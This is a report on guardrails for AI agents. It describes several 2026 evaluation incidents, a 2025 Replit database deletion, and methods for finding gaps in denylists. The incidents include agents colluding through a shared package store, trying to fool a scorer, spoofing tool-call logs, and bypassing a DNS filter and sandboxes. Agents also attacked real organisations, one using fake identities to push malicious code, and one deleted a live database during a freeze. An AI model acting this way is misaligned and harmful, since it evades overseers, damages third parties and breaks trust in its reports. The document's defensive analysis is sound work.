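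In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and all the agents shared.

Agents left messages for one another in this store and exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials belonging to users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and to download four private code repositories.

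Two staff from the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

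Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, and METR thinks the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

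### Coordination through a permitted service

METR explains that agents could set up the board without a break-in because the minimal permissions they needed to install packages also let them write messages. Each write was a permitted operation on a permitted service, so a rule that checked it alone would not block it. A log of one agent's run would give a monitor more information, but it wouldn't show that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were working together.

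Limits on each run also fail to contain a group of cooperating agents. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent then directed hundreds of others. Agents running low on budget volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the rest.

OpenAI had already shut down an earlier version of the board. Agents had been exchanging notes through Artifactory since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but they decided the run didn't need to stop. After heavy agent activity brought Artifactory down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw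 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises OpenAI's failure to act on these signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

The July repairs blocked particular paths, much as a denylist blocks particular commands. A ban on communication between separate runs would have been a different kind of rule, and it is hard to enforce while the runs share a service they can all write to. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the board's significance at the time.

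The agents in this incident used valid credentials and permitted tools, but they also broke into systems through previously unknown flaws, which a denylist can't include. A denylist could at most match some of the commands the agents ran once they were inside.

### What the agents did and why

The agents' actions and messages are well documented, but their motives are less certain. OpenAI calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks and says in its technical report that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

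METR's evidence includes a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI classifier tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these tags carefully, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for its analysis. The two motives also overlap, since records of other runs could contain clues about the scorer.

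The transcripts suggest that the agents recognised they were out of bounds, which matters for guardrails. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In July, before METR's investigation, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

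A model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour. But if the agents could tell from the task that the attack was out of scope, a separate reviewer with the same information probably could have too.

The investigation also gives some reason to doubt the logs that a monitor would use. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had "spoofed", meaning the record didn't match what the machine had done. In the most advanced version, the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered output in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless the two organisations mean different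 logs.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions that agents in these tests took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. Another action involved coordination, as at OpenAI. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

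Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they aren't independent failures, and the number of runs is a better measure. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, but that rate applies to one difficult exercise under unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also acted out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

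AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it hadn't told them not to use that access against real people. AISI leaves open how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

### Anthropic's agents and the missing boundary

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that in six of those runs Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running them.

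The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026.
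- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment. That is fair for the early part of each run, because Anthropic had given the models false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of models.

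The six runs also don't give a reliable failure rate. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

### Which rules were in force

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on name lookups and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The agent had found a path that the filter didn't cover, like the covert channels that Lampson thought nobody could reliably list.

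The table compares the controls in the four sets of incidents.

| Incident | Missing category | Control in force | Absent or switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Scope, coordination between agents, an unlisted channel | Network limits | Cyber classifiers, production system prompts, review of tool calls |
| AISI | Scope, coordination between agents | A sandbox protecting AISI's other systems | Cyber classifiers, limits on internet use, purpose-built live monitoring |
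| Anthropic | Scope | A false statement in the prompt that there was no internet access | Usual classifiers and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An unlisted channel | A filter on name lookups | Not known |

The incidents show kinds of action that someone writing a denylist would have had to anticipate, and that three organisations with expert security staff had not adequately covered. They don't show a denylist failing, because OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic mention no denylist of tool calls in their descriptions of the summer's test environments, and METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

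In Anthropic's case, a simple network allowlist would probably have been enough. The exercise had a known set of target machines, so the allowlist could have blocked everything else, regardless of the model's reasoning. A denylist would have had to include every real organisation on the internet.

AISI's problem was harder, because its agents needed some outside access. An allowlist of useful sites might well include GitHub, where developers publish tools, but the agent also proposed its malicious code there, so the rule would have to distinguish downloading from posting. AISI now plans finer network controls for its cyber ranges and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

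### A deleted database in ordinary use

Customers' agents also exceed their authority, usually in less elaborate ways. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's live database while he was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin said he had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

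Replit's agent had valid access to the database, and changing databases was part of its job. The deletion was wrong because the database was live and a freeze was in effect. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, so nothing prevented the agent from violating it. A deny rule against deleting tables might have prevented this accident, but it would also have blocked routine work on test databases. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which reduces the access an agent can misuse without relying on a rule that matches the dangerous command.

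### A reviewer that knows the request

The reviewing model in Anthropic's auto mode receives some of the information that a deny rule lacks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of overeager actions that the reviewer should stop. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project's code), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. In another, an agent gets a login error and searches for other credentials, as the office agent did.

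The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it can compare an action with the request. Anthropic withholds two things from the reviewer: the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the action, and tool results, which might contain injected instructions. Anthropic tested the complete system on three sets of actions before making it the default.

| Test set | Number | Error measured | Rate |
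|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic's internal use | 10,000 | False alarm | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss | 17% |
| Artificial attempts at exfiltration | 1,000 | Miss | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant here but the least precise. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed and reported, and the reviewer may do worse on subtler ones. According to Anthropic, the reviewer usually identified a missed action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. Seeing the user's request therefore doesn't prevent the reviewer from misjudging what it covers.

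False alarms are rare for a single call but add up over a long task. If errors were independent, an agent that made 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. This rate is tolerable if the agent can find another acceptable way to continue, and it is far less disruptive than asking the user about every call.

OpenAI's auto-review might have helped in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later tested it on a set of the agents' recorded runs, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or a false-alarm rate. A replay also can't show what the agents, which were unusually persistent, would have tried after a refusal. In ordinary use, auto-review checks only calls that need elevated permissions, so it might never examine a message written with the permissions for installing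 a package.

### Monitoring sequences and groups

A reviewer that blocks individual calls can also miss a plan that develops over many steps. OpenAI was already monitoring long sessions by its internal coding agents, and after the incident it extended this monitoring to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models. The monitors examine the agents' written reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs such as exfiltration or attempts to bypass a safeguard. Serious alerts go to staff on call at any hour.

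OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and it hasn't published a false-alarm rate for the system.

An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. The June alert led staff to the message board, but they let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, which will include unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

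## How to search for missing categories systematically

OpenAI is listing unauthorised coordination only after it happened, and an administrator would rather find a missing class before an agent does. At least five methods can help, and they miss different things. The office agent, with six tools and four deny rules, is small enough to try all five on.

### Comparing the rules with a catalogue

The easiest method is to check each entry in an existing list of threats against the denylist. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released such a list for agents in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the ten entries as a response to real incidents and names an example for most of them.

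OWASP names its entries after what goes wrong. A rule writer also needs to know what information a check would require, so the table adds a column for that and another for what the office's four rules would stop. Both columns are an interpretation and not part of OWASP's list.

| OWASP entry | What a check would need to see | What the office's rules stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | The user's request, and where each argument came from | Mail and web requests to listed addresses |
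| Tool misuse | What the call will do, and whether the task needs it | Listed deletion commands |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Whose login the agent is using, and who allowed it | Reading of listed credential files |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Whether a tool or plugin is the reviewed version | Nothing |
| Unexpected code execution | What the code does when it runs | Commands that contain listed text |
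| Memory and context poisoning | Where a saved note came from | Nothing |
| Insecure communication between agents | Who really sent a message | Nothing, but the office has only one agent |
| Cascading failures | What later stages do with a result | Nothing |
| Exploitation of human trust | Whether the agent's explanation to the user is true | Nothing |
| Rogue agents | The user's request and the whole run | Only the listed actions |

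In every row, the check needs information that isn't in the text of a single call. The comparison takes an hour or two and also gives the administrator several classes to consider, such as changed plugins and poisoned notes.

The entries are broad, so it is easy to count one as covered too soon. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes tool misuse as legitimate tools being misused because of ambiguous prompts, excessive permissions or poisoned inputs. The administrator could tick this entry because the office has a rule against deleting folders, even though nothing stops the agent from emailing an internal price list to every customer after a vague request. It is safer to list a few specific things this agent could do with its tools under each entry.

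The category names can also point towards the wrong remedy. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the incident under "rogue agents", next to misalignment and concealment. But a check that could prevent a repeat would need to take the freeze into account, whatever the agent's motive.

The other well-known catalogue is MITRE ATLAS, which lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its techniques for agents include poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration and sending data out through its tools. The entry on configuration would help the office, because none of the office's four rules stops the agent from editing the file that contains them. But ATLAS describes adversaries, so it is a poor guide to what an overeager or mistaken agent might do.

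*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares how well 16 security frameworks cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's initiative on agents, which includes more than the Top 10, had the highest coverage at 65.3%, and ATLAS reached 52.8%. OWASP gave a direct and specific remedy for only 14.5% of the threats, and ATLAS for 9.8%. Five threats had no coverage in any of the frameworks. Data leakage was among the worst-covered areas, which matters for an office agent that handles customer records.

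The exact percentages deserve little weight. A language model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified professional did the first review. The model was also prompted for threats that differ from those of single AI systems, so guidance written for single systems was bound to score badly. And according to the abstract, no framework covers most of any category, which contradicts the 65.3% figure unless the two measure coverage differently. The study is stronger evidence that catalogues differ than it is of how complete each one is.

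A public catalogue also can't include what is specific to one firm, such as the office's rule that the agent must open the current price list before it sends a quote.

### Working back from losses

STPA starts from what people want to avoid, which makes it better at finding harms specific to a firm. It grew out of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, and engineers use it in aviation and for self-driving vehicles. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarises her view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. If the office agent leaked customer data by combining two permitted calls, that would be an accident of this kind.

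Doshi and colleagues adapted the method to agents in January 2026. They illustrate it with the calendar agent, which can list events, change them and send email. In one email, the agent reveals an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The user had approved moving a meeting but not telling colleagues the reason, and no attacker was involved.

The analyst first lists everyone the agent affects, here the user and their colleagues at the meeting. For each of them, the analyst identifies what they value and what would count as a loss. The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so the losses include a leak of private information and a delay in telling the colleagues. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email, and decides which losses are serious enough to address.

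The analyst then writes requirements. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two: emails about an event must contain only its essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change.

A program can't enforce the first requirement as written, because it would have to recognise a private reason. Doshi and colleagues therefore replace it with a rule about labels. All details of an event are private to its attendees, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The medical appointment has only one attendee, so the rule prevents any email about it from going to the colleagues, even if nobody thought of medical appointments beforehand.

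Their rules come in four tiers.

| Tier | What the harness does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a flow | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | An email to each person attending must follow every change |
| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking | The first notice to each person after a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether to include something private |

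A denylist has no equivalent of the mustlist, because a harness that can only block can't make the agent send the notice.

Rules in different tiers can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a cautious option, blocking all email once the agent has listed the events. But the agent presumably has to list the events to find a clash, and the mustlist then requires it to send email, so an agent under both rules could never finish its main task. Their more flexible options, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, avoid the conflict.

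For the office agent, part of the analysis might look like this.

| Who could lose | Loss | Unsafe behaviour | Rule and tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | Competitors learn her prices | The agent copies a passage from her contract into an offer to someone else | One customer's data may not go to another (blocklist) |
| A customer | Nobody deals with her complaint | The agent files the message and moves on | A reply or a referral must follow every complaint (mustlist) |
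| The firm's owner | Nobody can find out what went wrong | The agent switches off the activity log | The agent may not change the log's settings (blocklist) |

The gap over logs appears here because the analysis asks what the owner would need after an accident.

The full method also has a checklist for finding unsafe behaviour. A control action can cause harm if the controller doesn't take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For `send_mail`, the agent might never answer a complaint, send a contract to the wrong person, send a quote before opening the price list, or warn only half the customers about a faulty product. Checking six tools for four types of problem gives the administrator 24 questions. Of these four examples, a deny rule could help only with the misdirected contract.

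Answering such questions is tedious, and researchers have begun to use language models for it. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of problem. For each slot, the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool found between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system.

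The model has to fill every slot, but it may fill some of them badly. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools may cite safety standards that don't exist or write constraints too vague to test. When they ran the tool on its own design, a pair of Claude models recovered 18 of the 21 principles that guide its analyses and a weaker pair recovered 12, so the result depends a good deal on the model.

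STPA tends to miss whatever the analyst leaves out of the system model. If the model includes six tools but no name lookups, none of the 24 questions will lead to a name lookup. STPA also needs a clear idea of what the agent is for. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task because they think it is hard to state precise requirements for a general-purpose one. They haven't yet measured how many risky interactions their process finds, but list this as a next step.

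### Listing flows instead of actions

An administrator might instead try to go through every sequence of tool calls the agent could make. With six tools, there are $6^3 = 216$ sequences of three calls and more than 60 million sequences of ten. But most of these differ in ways that don't matter. If the customer list reaches an outsider, it makes little difference how many calls it took.

An administrator therefore only needs to judge each pair of a source and a sink. The office agent gets sensitive data from three tools, `read_mail`, `read_file` and `query_customers`, and can send data out through three others, `send_mail`, `fetch_url` and `run_shell`. That gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ flows, and the administrator could decide on all of them in an afternoon.

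| Source | Into `send_mail` | Into `fetch_url` | Into `run_shell` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | Allow replies within the same conversation, otherwise ask | Allow a tracking number to the courier's site, otherwise block | Allow without network access |
| `read_file` | Allow if the recipient may already read the file, otherwise ask | Block | Allow without network access |
| `query_customers` | Allow a customer's own details to that customer, otherwise ask | Block | Allow without network access |

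The office's four rules never connect the data with the place it is going.

The nine flows concern secrecy, so untrusted data needs a second table, with `read_mail` and `fetch_url` as sources and every tool that can change something as a sink. The courier's false message about Ms Okafor's address belongs in the flow from `read_mail` to the recipient of `send_mail`. `run_shell` is a sink, but it can also read files, so a strict administrator would count it as a source too.

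A list of data flows can show what to fix more clearly than an attack catalogue. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub in which injected instructions made an agent read private files and publish them in a public commit or pull request (a proposed change to a project). OWASP lists a GitHub exploit under supply chain vulnerabilities, which might lead an administrator to inspect plugins. Described as a flow, the case is private data going into a public sink.

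Somebody has to label the tools and the data. Doshi and colleagues would let a label be "unsure" when, for example, nobody knows whether an event's title contains personal information, and the harness would then ask the user. This is better than forcing a guess, though users will get a lot of prompts if an administrator leaves many labels unsure.

Flow lists miss any sink that nobody recognised as one, such as a name lookup or a folder that the firm shares with a supplier. They also miss harm that involves no movement of data, such as a deleted folder or an unanswered complaint. And a permissible flow can still happen in an unacceptable way, as when the scheduling assistant sent an ordinary proposal but revealed a secret by its choice of free slot.

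#### Searching for violations by machine

Once the tools, labels and rules are written down, a program can search for ways around the rules. Doshi and colleagues used Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic, which comes with a program called the Alloy Analyzer. Their description covers the steps of a run, the tools, and the messages between them with their labels. It also defines the harm as a true-or-false condition. For instance, `private_leak` is true if private data reaches a tool that isn't authorised to receive it.

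The analyser then searches for a trace $\sigma$ of at most $k$ steps that obeys the rules and still causes the harm:

$$\exists\, \sigma : \quad |\sigma| \leq k \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Rules}(\sigma) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Leak}(\sigma)$$

If the analyser finds a violation, the designer can see from the trace exactly how the rules fail. Otherwise, the model contains no violation of the length searched. Without any rules, the analyser quickly found a way for private data to get into an outside email. With the rules, it found no violation, but it still found traces in which the agent creates an event, moves it and notifies the participants without a leak. Searching for such traces is just as useful as searching for violations, because it would expose a pair of rules that together prevent the agent from doing its job.

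Suppose the office's harness stops anything labelled as customer data from leaving, but loses the label when the agent saves data to a file. The agent could call `query_customers`, save the result with `run_shell`, open the file with `read_file` and send it with `send_mail`. The analyser would find this trace with $k = 4$, but would report no problem with $k = 3$.

Users of Alloy accept this risk because, in their experience, most design flaws show up in small examples. That may well be true of lost labels, but it is less likely for harm that builds up, such as ten emails that each contain a tenth of the customer list. Doshi and colleagues conclude that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", but this holds only for traces within their bound, which they don't report. It also holds only for tools that behave as the model describes, since the search can't find a channel that the model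 leaves out.

### Starting from an effect

Testing the real system can reveal channels that nobody has described. The tester chooses a harmful effect and tries every way of producing it, as ShellSieve did for seven file operations.

For the office, the effect might be that someone outside the firm obtains the customer list. The administrator copies the office system, adds an invented customer to the copy's database, and sets up an outside mailbox and web server. A tester then tries to get the invented name to the mailbox or server by any route the agent could use. Each route that works without triggering a rule is a gap. The result doesn't depend on how a command is worded or whether anyone has labelled a tool as a sink.

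The tester needs a good definition of the effect. If the test for lost invoices only checks whether the files still exist, it will miss an agent that overwrites them with blank pages or changes the permissions so that nobody can open them. A better test checks whether the bookkeeper can still open and read last month's invoices. The losses from an STPA analysis are a good starting point, since they describe what people care about.

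Effect-first tests also show where one control, such as a filter on the office's internet connection, could replace several rules about commands.

The main weakness is that a test finds only the effects it measures. A program can detect an invented name on an outside server, but it can't easily detect that the agent gave a customer a false delivery date. Slow effects, such as a false note that changes an email a month later, are also hard to catch. The copy also has to include everything the real system includes. If it lacks the nightly maintenance program, the tester won't discover that the program runs scripts the agent has saved. A handoff audit like Meged's can supply a list of what to copy.

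### Turning failures into tests

Every incident and successful test attack reveals at least one gap. The administrator can turn each into a test and repeat it after any change to the rules, tools or model. After the false courier message, for example, the office would keep a test in which a stranger's email supplies a new address for Ms Okafor. It should also keep a harmless version in which she has really moved. Otherwise, a rule that blocks every email to her would pass the tests.

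A fixed set of tests is good for comparing versions of a guardrail, but it can't find a new class of attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, should also discover new failures. It therefore scores an automated red team on novelty (distance from known attacks) and on how many of six threat categories its attacks reach.

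Software can also write the rules. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) built HARD, a system that runs attacks on an agent, collects the ones that succeed, and uses a language model to repair each failure. If a specific call did the harm, the model writes a deny rule for that kind of call. If the failure depended on intent or trust, the model writes a general instruction for the agent's prompt.

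Ruan and colleagues tested the deny rules alone against attacks that spread a harmful goal over several plausible requests. After five rounds, the system had written 97 rules.

| Cases | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Those the rules came from | 36.6% | 23.2% |
| New cases | 28.9% | 26.5% |

These percentages are consistent with the sizes of the two sets, 82 and 83 cases, which would mean that the 97 rules stopped eleven more attacks among the cases they came from and two more among the new ones. Ruan and colleagues conclude that such rules can fit the attacks they were based on while giving little protection against others. Writing one deny rule after each incident could easily have the same result.

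The learned instructions did much better. With those alone, the attacks succeeded in 4.8% of new cases, compared with 30.9% when the agent had no added defence. (The 30.9% comes from a different part of the paper than the 28.9% baseline in the table, and the two differ slightly.) The instructions describe what an attacker abuses, such as the disclosure of secrets, rather than the command used. But the harness doesn't enforce instructions, so they can't replace a rule against something that must never happen.

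Automatic repair can also make an agent worse at legitimate tasks. When GPT-5.5 wrote the repairs, the success rate of attacks through the agent's stored memory fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the agent's score for completing the user's own task during an attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%. The agent still scored 94.9% on a separate set of harmless tasks, so an administrator who tested attacks and ordinary work only separately would have missed this drop.

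All these tests used one agent model and a benchmark that several of the same researchers created. Some results for the combination of rules and instructions also differ between the paper's text and its tables. The comparison between old and new cases is the most useful part, and its result fits what one would expect of rules that match particular calls.

### When to stop

None of the five methods can show that the list is complete. One practical sign that it may be close is that new failures keep falling into classes the administrator already has. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one area of use, the number of recurring types of failure grows no faster than logarithmically with the number of failures observed. If growth followed that curve, each doubling of observed failures would add about the same number of types. An administrator who found two new classes between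 the 100th failure and the 200th would then have to collect 200 more failures to find the next two. This is only a postulate so far. According to the paper, existing catalogues give the final number of types but not how that number grew as failures were observed.

A method called capture–recapture estimates how many categories are still missing. Ecologists use it to count animals they can't see all at once, and software engineers adopted it to estimate how many faults remain in a document or program after several people have inspected it. No study appears to have tested it on classes of agent failure, so the following numbers are an illustration.

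Suppose two teams search for gaps in the office agent's rules without talking to each other. One finds 12 classes and the other finds 10, and 6 classes are on both lists. Together they have $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ distinct classes. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 10 classes are half of the total, so the total is 20:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

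If two teams search separately for attack classes, the total number of classes can be estimated as $n_1 n_2 / m$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each team found and $m$ is the number they share. Suppose one team finds 12 classes, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 20, and the teams have found 16 distinct classes, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. If the teams had shared five classes instead of six, it would be 24, with seven undiscovered.

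The calculation assumes independence, meaning that a class is no more likely to be on the second team's list because it is on the first team's. Separate rooms aren't enough to ensure this, because some classes are easier to find than others. Suppose there are really 30 classes. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 11 and they share about 8.3, which gives an estimate of

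$$\frac{11 \times 11}{8.3} \approx 14.6$$

The teams have found nearly 14 distinct classes, and 16 are left, almost all of them obscure. From the classes they found, the teams would conclude that about one is left.

Shared habits have the same effect, and language models may have many in common. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave models program files with a known number of security flaws. In files with nine flaws, the models typically found three or four, as if they had stopped searching early. Those models are now old, and newer ones may search longer. But if both teams ask similar models for ideas, the models may well stop at the same familiar classes, and the large overlap will make the teams' lists look more complete than they are.

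The estimate can also be too high. If one team works only from OWASP's list and the other only from data flows, they will find few of the same classes because they looked in different places. The overlap will also look too small if the teams describe the same class in different words and nobody notices. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared analyses by the names models had given to items, and reported complete disagreement between analyses that used synonyms. A person should match the two lists by meaning before counting the overlap.

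Somebody should also check that the calculation took place. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that was told to estimate the number of unique documents by capture–recapture. The agent named the method but scaled up a small sample instead of using the overlap between samples.

The estimate counts undiscovered classes but doesn't measure how bad they are. One undiscovered way to lose every invoice is less tolerable than four undiscovered ways to send a clumsy email, so the office should keep backups that the agent can't reach, whatever the estimate is. The administrator also has to search again when the agent changes. For example, a seventh tool that posts to the firm's public website would increase the number of flows from nine to 12 and the number of questions from 24 to 28.
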